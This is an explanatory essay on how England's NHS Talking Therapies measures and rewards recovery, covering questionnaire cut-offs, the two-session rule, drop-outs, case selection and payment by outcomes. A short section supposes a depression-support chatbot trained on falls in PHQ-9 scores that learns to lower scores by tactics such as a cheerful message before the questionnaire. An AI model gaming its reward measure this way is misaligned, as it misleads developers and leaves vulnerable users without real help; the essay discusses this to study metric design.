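# What England's talking-therapy recovery targets teach about rewarding AI systems on outcomes

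## England's talking-therapy programme and its targets

NHS Talking Therapies is England's free national programme of psychological treatment for adults with anxiety or depression. It began in 2008 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) and took its present name in 2023. Patients fill in short questionnaires about their symptoms at every session, and NHS England, which oversees the health service nationally, publishes the share of patients whose scores fell far enough to count as recovery. The programme has had a target for that share from the start, and from 2018 the local bodies that buy care had to tie some of the services' income to outcomes. People who build or buy AI systems set up a similar arrangement when they train a model on a score of how its users fared, or pay for it according to that score.

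### Why the government founded it

Clark (2011), in *Implementing NICE guidelines for the psychological treatment of depression and anxiety disorders*, traces the programme to two developments. This is an insider's account, as David Clark, an Oxford psychologist, is the programme's national clinical adviser. First, from 2004 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to offer, reviewed the evidence on depression and anxiety and strongly supported certain talking therapies. It recommended cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going, for depression and all the anxiety disorders, but England had too few therapists to provide it. Second, economists and clinical researchers were arguing that more therapy would largely pay for itself by reducing spending on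 welfare benefits and medical care and by bringing in taxes from people who returned to work. *The Depression Report*, a pamphlet making this case, went out with every copy of the *Observer* newspaper on 18 June 2006.

The government first paid for two pilots, in Doncaster and the London borough of Newham, which together saw more than 3,500 people in their first year. Of the patients who had at least two sessions, 55% in Newham and 56% in Doncaster recovered. Patients counted as recovered if they started above the clinical cut-off on a depression or anxiety questionnaire and ended below the cut-offs on both.

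The pilots also led the national programme to adopt questionnaires at every session. In both Doncaster and Newham, patients filled in one pair of questionnaires at every contact and a different questionnaire only at the start and end of treatment. The every-contact questionnaires produced before-and-after scores for 99% of patients in Doncaster and 88% in Newham, because the last available score could be used when somebody stopped coming. The start-and-end questionnaire produced them for only 6% and 54%. In Newham, the patients who never handed in the final form had improved less than half as much as those who did, so a service relying on that form alone would have looked better than it was.

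Self-referral also originated in the pilots. Since 1948 most patients had needed a letter from their general practitioner (GP) to see a specialist therapist. In Newham, people who referred themselves had symptom scores as high as those of patients referred by GPs, and their ethnic mix was closer to that of the area.

In October 2007 the government announced the national programme, with £309 million over three years and a plan to train up to 3,600 new therapists.

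### What a patient meets

Patients can refer themselves or come through a GP, a hospital or a voluntary organisation. A clinician then assesses what the main problem is, how long it has lasted, what keeps it going, whether the person is at risk and whether this is the right service for them (NHS England, *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual*, 2018). People whose main problem is psychosis, bipolar disorder or an eating disorder need a different service, as do people with clear plans to end their lives. Some patients leave after the assessment with advice or directions to other help.

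The rest start treatment under stepped care, in which services offer the least intrusive treatment likely to work. Many people with milder problems start with low-intensity treatment, in which a psychological wellbeing practitioner coaches them through a self-help workbook or an online course. Those who do not fully recover should move up to high-intensity treatment, typically a course of sessions with a CBT therapist. People with more severe depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or social anxiety should go straight to high-intensity treatment.

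Patients fill in two questionnaires throughout this process. The PHQ-9 lists nine symptoms of depression, including low mood, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of self-harm, and the patient marks how often each has been a bother over the past two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. The GAD-7 works the same way for seven symptoms of anxiety, with a total between 0 and 21. The programme counts a patient who scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9, or 8 or more on the GAD-7, as a clinical case, and calls being in that range "caseness". For some anxiety disorders, therapists should replace the GAD-7 with a more specific questionnaire, because the GAD-7 has no questions about symptoms such as intrusive memories or avoiding places.

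Treatment ends when the patient is discharged, and the last score on file becomes the final score. If the patient has had at least two treatment sessions by then, the programme counts the course of treatment as completed and includes the patient in the outcome figures.

The programme is now very large. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) records 1.81 million referrals in the year, 1.17 million referrals that reached a service and 674,683 completed courses, with an average of 8.6 sessions. These totals do not all cover the same people, because many referrals run from one year into the next.

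### Where the 50% target came from

Treatments usually work somewhat less well in ordinary clinics than in clinical trials. The programme's founders still aimed to match the trial results, and NHS England says this aim led to the target that at least 50% of people who complete treatment should recover.

The comparison with trials is limited because the pilots, unlike trials, had no control group to show how many patients would have recovered without treatment. Clark recognised this early and split the pilot patients by how long they had been ill. Among those ill for more than six months, 52% recovered at each site, well above the 5% to 20% that one might expect from natural recovery or minimal help. Among the recent cases, Clark could not rule out that much of the improvement would have happened anyway. The national target is based on a recovery rate from the trials, but it has no control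 group and does not separate patients by length of illness. A service therefore gets the same credit for a recovery it caused as for one that would have happened with time alone.

For years the programme missed the target. The Health Foundation's *IAPT and targets* (2015), by the policy fellow Felicity Dormon, put the recovery rate at 45.4% in early 2015, part of a plateau that began in 2011. The health-service trade journal HSJ reported that the programme first reached 50% in January 2017, when 50.1% of the roughly 42,700 people who finished a course recovered. Local rates ranged from 17% to 86%. Simon Wessely, then president of the Royal College of Psychiatrists, called the scale of the achievement unique in the world, but also noted that the figure includes natural recovery and leaves out everyone who failed to engage or had fewer than two sessions. Whether the programme matches the trials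 is still in dispute. Scott (2020), in *Ensuring that the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) programme*, objects to using a favourable review of ten years of the programme's results to justify the service.

### Access and waiting times

Besides the recovery target, services were supposed to be treating 15% of the estimated 6.1 million people with anxiety or depression each year by March 2015. They reached an annual rate of 15.6%, after what Dormon guessed was a last-minute rush. Dormon thought the push to treat more people had arguably lowered recovery rates. That suspicion is reasonable but can't be confirmed, because nobody knows what recovery rates would have been without the push.

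The government then introduced waiting-time standards. By March 2016, 75% of patients were to start treatment within six weeks of referral and 95% within 18 weeks. Services were already meeting both standards when the government introduced them, and they still do. In June 2026 the figures were 85.2% and 97.7% (NHS England, 2026). Dormon warned in 2015 that a heavy emphasis on waits could tempt services to close their self-referral routes, and argued for keeping a target for activity alongside one for results.

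The access target later rose to 1.9 million people a year by 2023/24, according to the National Collaborating Centre for Mental Health's *The Improving Access to Psychological Therapies Manual* (2018). Services saw 1.24 million people in 2022/23, well below the target. NHS England's more recent targets count completed courses of treatment instead, so a person who comes once, gets advice and leaves no longer counts towards the target.

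### Payment by outcomes from 2018

Until the late 2010s, many services had block contracts, under which the local commissioner (the NHS body that buys care for an area) paid a fixed sum whatever the results. From April 2018, national payment rules required commissioners and providers to use an outcomes-based approach, according to NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Paying for quality and outcomes* (2018). Payment combined a basic price for assessment and treatment with an amount that depended on quality and outcomes.

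The rules left much to local negotiation. Each area could design its own scheme, provided that it took account of how severe and complex patients' problems were and drew on ten national outcome measures, according to National Health Executive's *NHSI to press ahead with two year tariff despite concerns raised*. The resulting schemes differed a lot in how hard they pressed on recovery:

- Birmingham planned to pay 95% of the total for assessment and treatment and 5% for quality and outcomes, and had not yet chosen the measures. South Staffordshire and Shropshire also capped the outcomes part at 5% of the treatment price, and expected each commissioner to weight the measures differently.
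- South Tees worked with penalties, which applied when a provider missed its contracted targets.
- Humber, which had moved to the new system in 2014, was paid patient by patient. The lowest price was for someone who started treatment and dropped out, a higher one for someone who finished without recovering, and the highest for someone who recovered.

Humber's managers reported shorter waits, a stable recovery rate of around 60% and a staff that grew from nine full-timers to about 100, but also a significant loss for the first nine months. This is the provider's own account and has no comparison area, so it cannot show how the payment scheme affected patients' health. The scheme does illustrate how widely "paid on outcomes" can vary, from a few per cent of a contract to a price for each recovered patient. HSJ reported that national guidance warned commissioners that withholding outcome payments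 from struggling providers risked an "adversarial relationship".

### From recovery to reliable recovery

A patient can cross the cut-off with a very small change in score. NHS England's *2024/25 priorities and operational planning guidance* (2024) replaces plain recovery with two stricter-sounding measures in its objectives. Reliable improvement means the score fell by more than measurement error, whether or not the patient crossed the cut-off. Reliable recovery means the patient improved reliably and also crossed the cut-off.

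The following year, NHS England's *2025/26 priorities and operational planning guidance* dropped talking therapies from the national success measures and mentioned only protected funding for them. NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* for 2026 to 2029 brought them back with higher targets. NHS financial years end in March.

| Target for | Completed courses | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
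|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 700,000 | 67% | 48% |
| End of 2026/27 | 805,000 | 69% | 51% |
| End of 2028/29 | 915,000 | 71% | 53% |

NHS England has also published figures for the current year that are lower than the framework's 69% and 51%. Its *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance May 2026* (2026) gives 68% and 50%, citing NHS England's web page *Service standards*. That page has both pairs, 69% and 51% under the heading on waiting times and 68% and 50% under the heading on outcomes. NHS England sets the targets in the framework, so 69% and 51% are the right figures for the end of 2026/27. *On the day briefing* (2025), from NHS Providers, the association that represents NHS trusts, also gives those figures. The lower pair may be an interim step that NHS England never removed from the page. The December 2025 edition of the monthly statistics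 still used 67% and 48%.

### Who feels each target

Ministers answer for the national totals. The UK Government's *Government response to the Health and Social Care Committee's fourth report* repeats the promise of 915,000 completed courses by March 2029. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression* page explains that local integrated care boards buy the services, while NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care oversee the programme. A board that falls behind has to account for it to NHS England, while a provider's poor results are published and may reduce its income if its contract ties payment to them.

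Within a provider, managers use the outcome figures to monitor their service and to discuss performance with commissioners and clinicians. Therapists review the scores in supervision, where, as NHS England recommends, a senior colleague goes through a patient's results with them, down to individual answers, to find where the patient got stuck. This is clinically useful, for example when it shows that a patient's score has not moved in five weeks. But the same scores are also used to calculate the provider's published rate, and the therapist who reads them helps decide what happens next. Because that rate describes a population, therapists mostly encounter it when a manager asks about their caseload.

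### Why a rewarded measure can drift from its goal

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart said of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities put pressure on it for control purposes. The broader version, known as Goodhart's law, is that when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure.

Before anyone rewards it, a depression score changes largely because people feel better or worse, so it is a fair guide to how they feel. But it also depends on who came for treatment, which week they filled in the form and how they understood the questions. A service rewarded for lower scores gets the reward whatever made them fall. If changing one of these other factors is easier than improving therapy, services will tend to put their effort there, and scores can improve while patients' health stays the same.

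In June 2026, 55,518 people who had started as clinical cases finished a course of treatment, and 26,698 of them (48.1%) reliably recovered. To reach the current target of 51%, services would have needed about 1,600 more reliable recoveries that month. Better treatment or a slightly easier mix of patients could have raised the percentage by the same amount. These figures don't show whether any service has taken in easier patients to raise its rate.

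Hospitals elsewhere in the NHS have certainly acted on their incentives to game targets. *Incentives in Healthcare Systems* describes how some took the wheels off trolleys to turn them into "beds", which met a target for time spent waiting on trolleys, and how patients waited in ambulances outside emergency departments that had a four-hour limit. The article also says there is no reason in principle why well-designed payments should not improve treatment. That seems right, because Goodhart's law describes a tendency whose strength depends on how easily services can improve their figures without improving treatment, and on whether anybody has stopped them from doing so. For example, because therapy patients now fill in questionnaires at every session, a service can no longer improve its figures much by losing the final forms of those who did badly.

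### Training on a metric and auditing on one

A chatbot might guide people through self-help for depression and have them complete the PHQ-9 questionnaire every week. Its developer could use the fall in score as a training signal. Over many rounds, software would adjust the model's internal settings to make replies that preceded larger falls more likely. This would reinforce good advice, but also anything else that lowers the score, such as a cheerful message just before the questionnaire. The second effect could occur without anyone intending or noticing it, because the score alone doesn't show which of the two caused the fall.

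Auditing uses the score only after training. Suppose the developer trains the chatbot on something else, perhaps therapists' ratings of its conversations, and an outside evaluator then compares its users' PHQ-9 scores with those of similar people who did not use it. The result informs a decision to release, buy or withdraw the product, but isn't used to train the model. Since training never pushed the chatbot towards quirks of the PHQ-9, a good result is stronger evidence that users have got better. The company might still skew the result by recruiting users who were likely to recover anyway, or by publishing only its best quarter.

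The line between auditing with a metric and training on it is not sharp. A developer who audits twenty versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best score has selected on the metric, which is a crude kind of training. Payment by results can have the same effect more slowly, as a company keeps whatever earned money last year. England's services are closer to the audited case, although supervision and payment both let the scores influence how therapists work. A therapist who suspects that a score fell for the wrong reason can disregard it and carry on treating the patient, whereas a training process will use that score like any other unless a developer has built in a check.

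## How recovery is calculated and what it leaves out

Judging or paying a service by its results requires turning each patient's questionnaire scores into a success or a failure. NHS Talking Therapies does this by comparing the patient's first and last recorded scores, ignoring any in between.

### Four definitions

- Caseness means a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, or a GAD-7 score of 8 or more.
- Recovery means that the patient started at caseness and ended with a PHQ-9 score of 9 or less and a GAD-7 score of 7 or less.
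- Reliable improvement means that the PHQ-9 score fell by at least 6 points, or the GAD-7 score by at least 4, and that neither score rose by that much.
- Reliable recovery means recovery and reliable improvement together.

*Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies*, an evaluation of a new way of combining treatments, applies the same thresholds.

*Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England* (Fonagy and Clark, 2015) calls the recovery rule a "strict double criterion" because a patient whose depression lifts but who stays anxious does not count as recovered.

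The 6-point and 4-point thresholds exist because people's answers vary a little from one week to the next even when nothing about their health has changed. The usual way to set such a threshold comes from the psychologists Jacobson and Truax, who in 1991 proposed the formula

threshold = 1.96 × s × √2 × √(1 − r)

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between patients, and r is the questionnaire's reliability, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). If a patient hasn't really changed, their score will move by more than the formula's result only about one time in twenty. *Improving access to psychological therapy* (Clark, Layard and colleagues, 2009) reports a standard deviation of 6.2 for first PHQ-9 scores in the Doncaster pilot. With an assumed reliability of 0.9, the formula gives 5.4, so a score in whole points has to move by at least 6 to exceed it.

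Three invented patients show how the definitions come apart. Each has a GAD-7 score of 5 from beginning to end.

| Patient | First PHQ-9 | Last PHQ-9 | Recovery | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | 24 | 12 | No | Yes | No |
| Cal | 16 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ann counts as recovered because one answer on the form moved by one step. Ben's score has halved, from the severe range, but that improvement adds nothing to the recovery rate. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* makes the same point with a patient who starts at 21 and so needs a fall of 12 points to recover, which is one reason success rates differ with how ill people are at the start. Under the double criterion, Cal would have failed on all three measures if Cal's GAD-7 score had risen from 5 to 9, because Cal would have ended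 above the anxiety cut-off and reliably worse on anxiety.

Reliable recovery deals with Ann's case, but it keeps the cut-off, so a fall from 15 to 9 counts as recovery and a fall from 16 to 10 doesn't, although both are six points.

### The figures for March 2026

NHS England calculates the three national rates as follows:

- Recovery rate = recovered ÷ (finished courses − finished courses that did not start at caseness) = 28,245 ÷ (57,590 − 2,448) = 51.2%
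- Reliable recovery rate = reliably recovered ÷ (finished courses − finished courses that did not start at caseness) = 26,713 ÷ 55,142 = 48.4%
- Reliable improvement rate = reliably improved ÷ finished courses = 39,559 ÷ 57,590 = 68.7%

Reliable improvement has a larger denominator because people who were never clinical cases can't recover, by definition, but can still improve.

Subtracting one count from another shows that 1,532 patients, like Ann, recovered without improving reliably. They made up about one in eighteen recoveries, so the move from recovery to reliable recovery lowered the national rate by less than three percentage points. Patients like Ben are far more common. In total, 12,846 people improved reliably without reliably recovering. Only 2,448 patients started below caseness, so at least 10,398 of these people were clinical cases who got reliably better but still finished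 above a cut-off. That is nearly one in five of those who started as cases.

The rate has since slipped a little. It was 48.1% in June, and NHS England's two newest figures are 46.9% for July and 47.5% for August 2026. Reliable improvement was 67.8% in August. With more than 50,000 patients a month, the drop from June to July is too large to be chance, though it may reflect a change in the mix of patients.

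### The two-session rule

The programme counts a course as finished if the patient attended at least two treatment sessions, whether or not patient and therapist agreed to stop. The official rate therefore includes many people whom most readers would call drop-outs. It leaves out anyone who quit before the second treatment session.

Counting only patients who were recorded as completing treatment would have produced a much higher recovery rate. *Determinants of patient-reported outcome trajectories and symptomatic recovery* followed patients of services in Cambridgeshire, Peterborough and Sussex in 2018. Of the 20,959 who started at caseness and had full scores, services recorded only 10,308 as having completed treatment. The researchers had the data they needed for 8,114 of these, and 67% of them recovered, when the national rate was about half.

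Dividing the reliable recoveries by all referrals that ended, for any reason, would lower the rate from 48.4% to 17.4%. NHS England counted 153,696 such referrals in March 2026, and 57,590 of them (37%) were finished courses.

Neither figure is simply right. A referral can end because the person needed another service, wanted only advice, found a private therapist, got better while waiting or never picked up the phone. Clark and Layard's team published an unusually full breakdown for Doncaster, where 3,102 apparently suitable people passed through the service in its first 13 months:

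- 877 had no session. The service could not reach 42% of them, 27% refused treatment, and 31% agreed with the service not to come.
- 571 came once. For 44% of them, patient and service decided together that no more treatment was needed, often because debt advice or a voluntary group suited the problem better. Another 22% decided by themselves to stop, and 34% were never heard from again.
- 1,654 came at least twice, and these are the people behind the published recovery rate. (The pilots counted the assessment as one of the two sessions.)

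About 840 patients recovered, which was 56% of the clinical cases among those who came at least twice. The rate falls to about 32% if the denominator also includes people who refused or stopped coming, but not those who left by agreement, and to 27% if it includes all 3,102 people. Both lower rates are a bit too low, since roughly a tenth of the people were not clinical cases and some who left early must have recovered on their own. The 27% rate also counts a person sensibly sent to a debt adviser as a failed course of therapy. But the 56% rate is too high because it leaves out all 1,448 people who never reached a second session, nearly two thirds of whom left without agreeing it with the service.

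The national programme's recovery rate once varied similarly depending on which patients were counted. Scott (2018), in *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT)*, cites an analysis by Griffiths and Steen in which 44% of patients who finished treatment recovered, compared with 22% of those who started it and 12% of everyone referred.

The rule also creates an incentive, because a service loses nothing on this measure when a patient who was going to do badly leaves early. Suppose that 100 clinical cases would finish a course and 48 of them would reliably recover. If ten of the other 52 leave after one treatment session instead of two, they drop out of the denominator, and the rate rises from 48% to 53% (48 out of 90) even though no more patients recover. This example doesn't show that any service drives people away early.

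### The argument about drop-outs

In 2021/22 the programme received 1.81 million referrals, 1.24 million people entered treatment and 688,000 finished a course, or 38% of the number referred. The recovery rate that year was 50.2%, just over the target. PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* reported complaints from therapists who thought the completion and recovery figures should be considered together. Elizabeth Cotton, a psychotherapist and researcher at Cardiff Metropolitan University, called the gap between referral and completion "the worst kept secret in IAPT" and argued that leaving drop-outs out of the recovery rate makes the service look better than it is.

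Ruth Jones of the Psychotherapy and Counselling Union also complained that although most patients got a first appointment quickly, many then waited again for treatment, and some got worse while they waited. Patients waited 21 days on average for a first treatment session and another 50 days for a second. They count towards the outcome figures only once they have had that second session, so patients who leave during the longer wait don't lower the service's recovery rate. These criticisms come from people with a professional stake, and the national averages don't show how many patients left because of the wait.

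An NHS spokesperson replied that the programme had helped record numbers of people and that routine collection of outcomes was one of its key features. The NHS also said that most people who don't complete a course have more serious mental health problems, and hoped the new name would make clearer whom the service is for. If the people who leave early are more seriously ill, excluding them raises the recovery rate. *Investigating changes in mental health services utilisation in England*, the plan for a study of the pandemic years, however, warns that the two-session rule leaves out patients with milder problems. Both groups probably exist, but the published rate doesn't show which is larger.

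Fonagy and Clark gave a fuller defence of the programme in their answer to the psychiatrist Sami Timimi, who had cited a report that older counselling services did better for less money. They said that before 2008, services typically had final scores for fewer than 40% of their patients, while the new programme had them for 97% of patients who had two or more sessions. *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)* later put the figure at 98%. This matters because the pilots had found that patients with missing scores tended to be those who did badly.

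The programme is right about missing scores, and its figures are much less misleading than those of the services it replaced. But the 97% is a share of only the people who had two sessions, so the results of those who never reached a second session are still missing, however good the later record-keeping is.

The critics' 38% is flawed too, because it mixes poor access with poor therapy. According to *The 2018 UK NHS Digital annual report*, a commentary on the figures for 2017–18, 60% of referrals that year did not lead to a completed course, mainly because the person missed the first appointment or stopped after one session. Most of these people had hardly begun therapy, so it had little chance to help them. The 38% figure is therefore better evidence that the service loses people early than that its treatment doesn't work.

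In *Recovery, completion and further referral after Improving Access to Psychological Therapies*, Burke, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 121,548 records from Norfolk and Waveney. They found that younger people and people in deprived areas were less likely to complete treatment and less likely to recover. A recovery rate based on finished courses will therefore tend to cover an older and better-off group than the one that asked for help.

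### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect record of everyone's first and last scores would not show how much the therapy helped, because part of the fall in scores has other causes.

One of them is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Symptoms of depression come and go, and people tend to ask for help when they are at their worst. For a group with average score m, in which scores a few months apart have correlation r, people who score x today can expect a later score of about

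m + r × (x − m)

If the average is 12 and the correlation is 0.7, people who score 18 today will average 16.2 later without treatment. Some will fall much further. A patient whose PHQ-9 score has varied between 7 and 16 for years might seek help at 16 and fill in the last form at 8. The programme would record a reliable recovery. The 6-point threshold screens out small measurement errors, but it doesn't exclude this case because the patient really did feel better that week.

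Scott raises this problem and adds that scores can fall just because people fill in the same form repeatedly. Asking for the form at every session solved the problem of missing scores, but it also causes this repetition. Scott does not estimate how many points this could take off a score.

People also recover without professional help. The pilots' benchmark for long-standing problems, a recovery rate of 5% to 20%, came from people on waiting lists. About 20% of those with depression recovered, but rarely more than 5% of those with anxiety disorders. Recovery without therapy is far more common when the problem is new. In studies of people who had recently become depressed or anxious and got only modest care from their GP, 50% to 70% recovered within a few months.

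These numbers give a rough estimate for Doncaster, where a third of the people whose history was on file had been ill for less than six months. If 50% to 70% of that third and 5% to 20% of the rest would have recovered without therapy, then between 20% and 37% of the whole group would have. Doncaster's actual rate was 56%, so the treatment would account for 19 to 36 percentage points, which is a worthwhile effect but much smaller than the full recovery rate. The estimate is crude because only about half of the referrals had a recorded duration, and people who volunteer for trials may differ from people referred by a GP.

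The share of patients who would recover without treatment varies from place to place, which is a problem for a commissioner who pays by results. Suppose two services each produce 20 extra recoveries for every 100 patients, but 25 of the 100 would have recovered anyway in one town and 40 in the other. The services report recovery rates of 45% and 60%, so only the second meets a 50% target. A commissioner who pays for each recovery would also pay the second service a third more per patient for the same benefit.

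The standard way to measure a treatment's effect is to assign some patients at random to start now and others to start later, then compare recovery between the two groups. The pilots and the monthly statistics have no such control group, but a programme of this kind can include one. Norway ran a randomised trial of its own version, and *Cost–benefit of IAPT Norway and effects on work-related outcomes* (Smith, Clark and colleagues, 2025) is based on that trial.

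Because the programme has no control group, people have compared it with earlier services. Scott (2020), in *Ensuring that the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) programme*, cites a 2006 study of more than 11,000 clients of earlier counselling and therapy services. Between five and six in ten of them recovered, and Scott concludes that the programme has added nothing. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the earlier study used a different questionnaire and Fonagy and Clark's point about missing scores applies to comparisons of this kind. Scott makes a stronger case that a new service should show it works better than the alternative, and that the programme's recovery rate was never designed to show this.

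### Scott's diagnostic interviews

The most damaging figure in the debate comes from a 2018 study by Michael Scott, a Liverpool psychologist who works as an expert witness in personal injury cases. In that role, he interviewed 90 people who had been through the programme in the north-west of England and were making claims after accidents ranging from slips to serious road crashes. He relied on the SCID rather than the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. The SCID is a long structured interview in which the assessor goes through the symptoms of each disorder and judges whether each is present and serious enough to count. He counted people as recovered if they no longer met the criteria for any disorder.

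Seven of the 90 patients had recovered. The paper gives this as 9.2%, but it is 7.8%, and the few patients the paper excludes because their treatment was unfinished don't account for the difference. Both figures are far below the 50% recovery rate that the programme reports.

The choice of denominator explains only a little of the gap. Twenty-six of the 90 had attended fewer than two treatment sessions, so the official figures would have excluded them. Even if all seven recoveries were among the 62 who definitely had two or more sessions, the rate would be only 11%.

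More of the difference between 9% and 50% seems to come from the people in Scott's group. Scott found before-and-after questionnaire scores in GP records for 29 of them, and could apply the programme's own test to 25. Six had recovered, or 24%, which is about half the national average on the same test. The figure is fragile, and Scott has since warned against drawing conclusions from such a small subset, but it suggests that the questionnaires don't explain the whole difference.

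The group might be unusual. More than a third had post-traumatic stress disorder, and people who felt fine again within a few months had less reason to pursue a psychological claim, so Scott was less likely to see them. Claimants may also gain from appearing ill. Scott therefore screened everyone for faking and compared people treated before their claim began with people treated afterwards. About 14% of those treated before (three people) and 13% of those treated afterwards (eight people) had recovered from at least one disorder. These numbers are too small to rule out a sizeable difference. The comparison also doesn't correct for the selection of people who still had symptoms. Scott acknowledges that the sample may not represent the programme's patients and asked for a study that would interview people as they entered the programme.

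The study shows that, for at least some patients, a low score does not mean the disorder is gone. One client with a phobia of travelling by car was discharged because their avoidance score had fallen to zero. They were travelling by car again, but were still terrified when they did.

Most of the replies have not addressed the 9% figure. Binnie (2018), in *Medical approaches to suffering are limited*, agreed that Scott was right to question the recovery rates and called the results "quite shocking", but thought the recommendations flawed. As the title suggests, Binnie objected to criticising the programme from within the same medical view of suffering. That objection is about whether a diagnosis is the right measure, and it doesn't dispute the 9%. The favourable ten-year review of the programme used only the 29 patients with questionnaire scores and, as Scott complained in 2020, left out the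 interviews. In *Critiquing IAPT*, a letter to the British Psychological Society's magazine, Scott (2021) protested that the magazine had barely mentioned the study. The editor answered that readers had also attacked the magazine for being too critical of the programme.

The 9% figure is unreliable as an estimate of the programme's true recovery rate because it comes from a single assessor, already a critic of the service, who saw 90 people whom the courts had in effect selected. The finding is still a good reason to interview a random sample of ordinary patients, even though the programme has a high rate of completed questionnaires.

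### After the last session

The final score describes the patient in the week of the last appointment. Services have no duty to check how patients are doing after that, and PoliticsHome found several NHS trusts that don't. Camden and Islington, for example, did not routinely offer a follow-up appointment after six months and discharged people to their GP. Paul Atkinson, a psychotherapist who helped found a network offering free therapy, suspected that the NHS avoids follow-up because the results after six months would be "pretty awful".

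The pilot services in Doncaster and Newham did not routinely follow patients up, but in early 2008 they ran a one-off survey of people who had finished treatment an average of about ten months earlier. Among those who replied in Doncaster, 56% had recovered at the end of treatment and 50% were below the recovery cut-offs at follow-up. In Newham, the share fell from 57% to 42%. Average symptom scores had risen by about a point since the end of treatment but were still far lower than before it.

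Most of the improvement lasted among the people who answered, but only 51% of those contacted in Doncaster and 36% of those eligible in Newham did. The Doncaster respondents had also left treatment with lower depression scores than patients in general. Given what the pilots had found about people who don't return their forms, the decline across all patients was probably steeper. Clark and Layard's team recommended in 2009 that services check on patients three to six months after treatment and offer a few booster sessions to anyone whose symptoms were returning. The national recovery rate still stops at the last session, so it doesn't change if a patient relapses a month later or keeps improving and crosses the cut-off after discharge.

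## Case selection: who gets treated

A service can also raise its recovery rate by treating people who are more likely to end treatment below the cut-offs. This is an example of case selection, which means raising an outcome metric by changing who gets treated or who counts. Decisions about whom to accept and whom to send elsewhere affect who gets treated, and the two-session rule affects who counts.

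### Selection and triage

Every health service turns some people away, often rightly. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode needs a psychiatric team and would only lose time on a self-help workbook. This kind of triage differs from case selection in how much the excluded person would have gained from treatment. Sending someone to another service is good care when they would gain more there. But turning away someone who would have gained as much as anyone else but finished with a worse score improves the service's figures and leaves that person worse off.

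Two more invented patients, both with little anxiety, show how far apart gains and scores can be.

| Patient | First PHQ-9 | Last PHQ-9 with therapy | Last PHQ-9 without therapy | Gain from therapy | Reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 24 | 13 | 22 | 9 points | No |
| Eve | 14 | 7 | 8 | 1 point | Yes |

A service with one free place would do better on its target by treating Eve, even though treating Dee would do more good.

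Nobody can fill in this table for real patients, because each patient either gets the therapy or doesn't. Researchers rely on indirect signs, such as whether a service accepts less severely ill patients once its income depends on results, and where the people it turns away end up.

### How much the mix of patients matters

Wheeler, Orbell and Rakow (2023) measured how far a service's results depend on how ill its patients are at the start. They had first and last scores for 7,064 patients treated at one English service between January 2009 and February 2012, years before national rules tied payment to outcomes. They judged the same courses of treatment by different rules, including the programme's own recovery rule and a reliable-change rule, which required the PHQ-9 score to fall by at least 6 points and the GAD-7 score by at least 5. After excluding a few incomplete records and anyone who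 could not have succeeded under a given rule, they had 6,293 patients for the recovery rule and 6,170 for the reliable-change rule.

| Depression at the start (PHQ-9) | Success under the recovery rule | Success under the reliable-change rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (5–9) | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| Moderate (10–14) | 48.6% | 34.4% |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Severe (20–27) | 22.9% | 40.6% |

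Anxiety followed the same pattern. Recovery fell from 55.7% of patients with mild anxiety to 27.6% of those with severe anxiety, while success under the reliable-change rule rose from 23.2% to 42.2%. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, employment, attendance and several other factors. The odds of recovery were still nearly four times as high for mildly depressed patients as for severely depressed ones.

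Suppose a service treats 100 patients and replaces ten severely depressed ones with ten mildly depressed ones. Its therapy stays exactly the same.

- Under the recovery rule, the success rate changes by 10 × (0.615 − 0.229) = +3.9 percentage points.
- Under the reliable-change rule, it changes by 10 × (0.211 − 0.406) = −2.0 percentage points.

For comparison, the national reliable recovery rate in June 2026 was 2.9 points below its target. The swap would probably raise that rate less than it would raise the plain recovery rate, because patients with mild symptoms have less room to improve reliably.

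Much of the pattern in the table comes from the rules themselves, so it doesn't show that therapy works better for either mildly or severely ill people. Patients with mild depression were already below the PHQ-9 cut-off and counted as clinical cases only because of their anxiety, so they could recover by improving on the anxiety questionnaire while their PHQ-9 score stayed the same. To succeed under the reliable-change rule, they had to finish with a PHQ-9 score of 3 or less. Severely depressed patients had much more room to fall, and regression to the mean also lowered their scores. The study's reliable-change rule is also stricter than the programme's measure of reliable improvement, which requires a large enough fall on only one questionnaire. Mildly depressed patients with bad anxiety would do better than 21.1% on the national measure.

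Under either rule, a service would look better if it treated fewer people on long-term sick leave. Among people in work, 46.2% recovered, compared with 28.9% of people on long-term sick leave and 25.8% of students. Under the reliable-change rule, the figures were 42.6%, 29.2% and 29.8%. Changing the definition of success therefore can't remove the incentive to select patients.

All of this is evidence that services have an incentive to choose patients who will improve their figures. The data come from a single service, and they don't show that it, or any other, did so.

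### The 2018 payment rule

The national payment rules of 2018 combined the two ideas of success, reliable improvement and recovery. Clinical outcomes determined half of the outcomes part of the payment, and nine other measures determined the rest. For the clinical half, a service earned nothing for a patient who had not reliably improved, and the full amount for one who had reliably improved and finished below the recovery cut-offs. If a patient had reliably improved but was still above a cut-off, the service earned an amount proportional to how far the patient had moved towards recovery.

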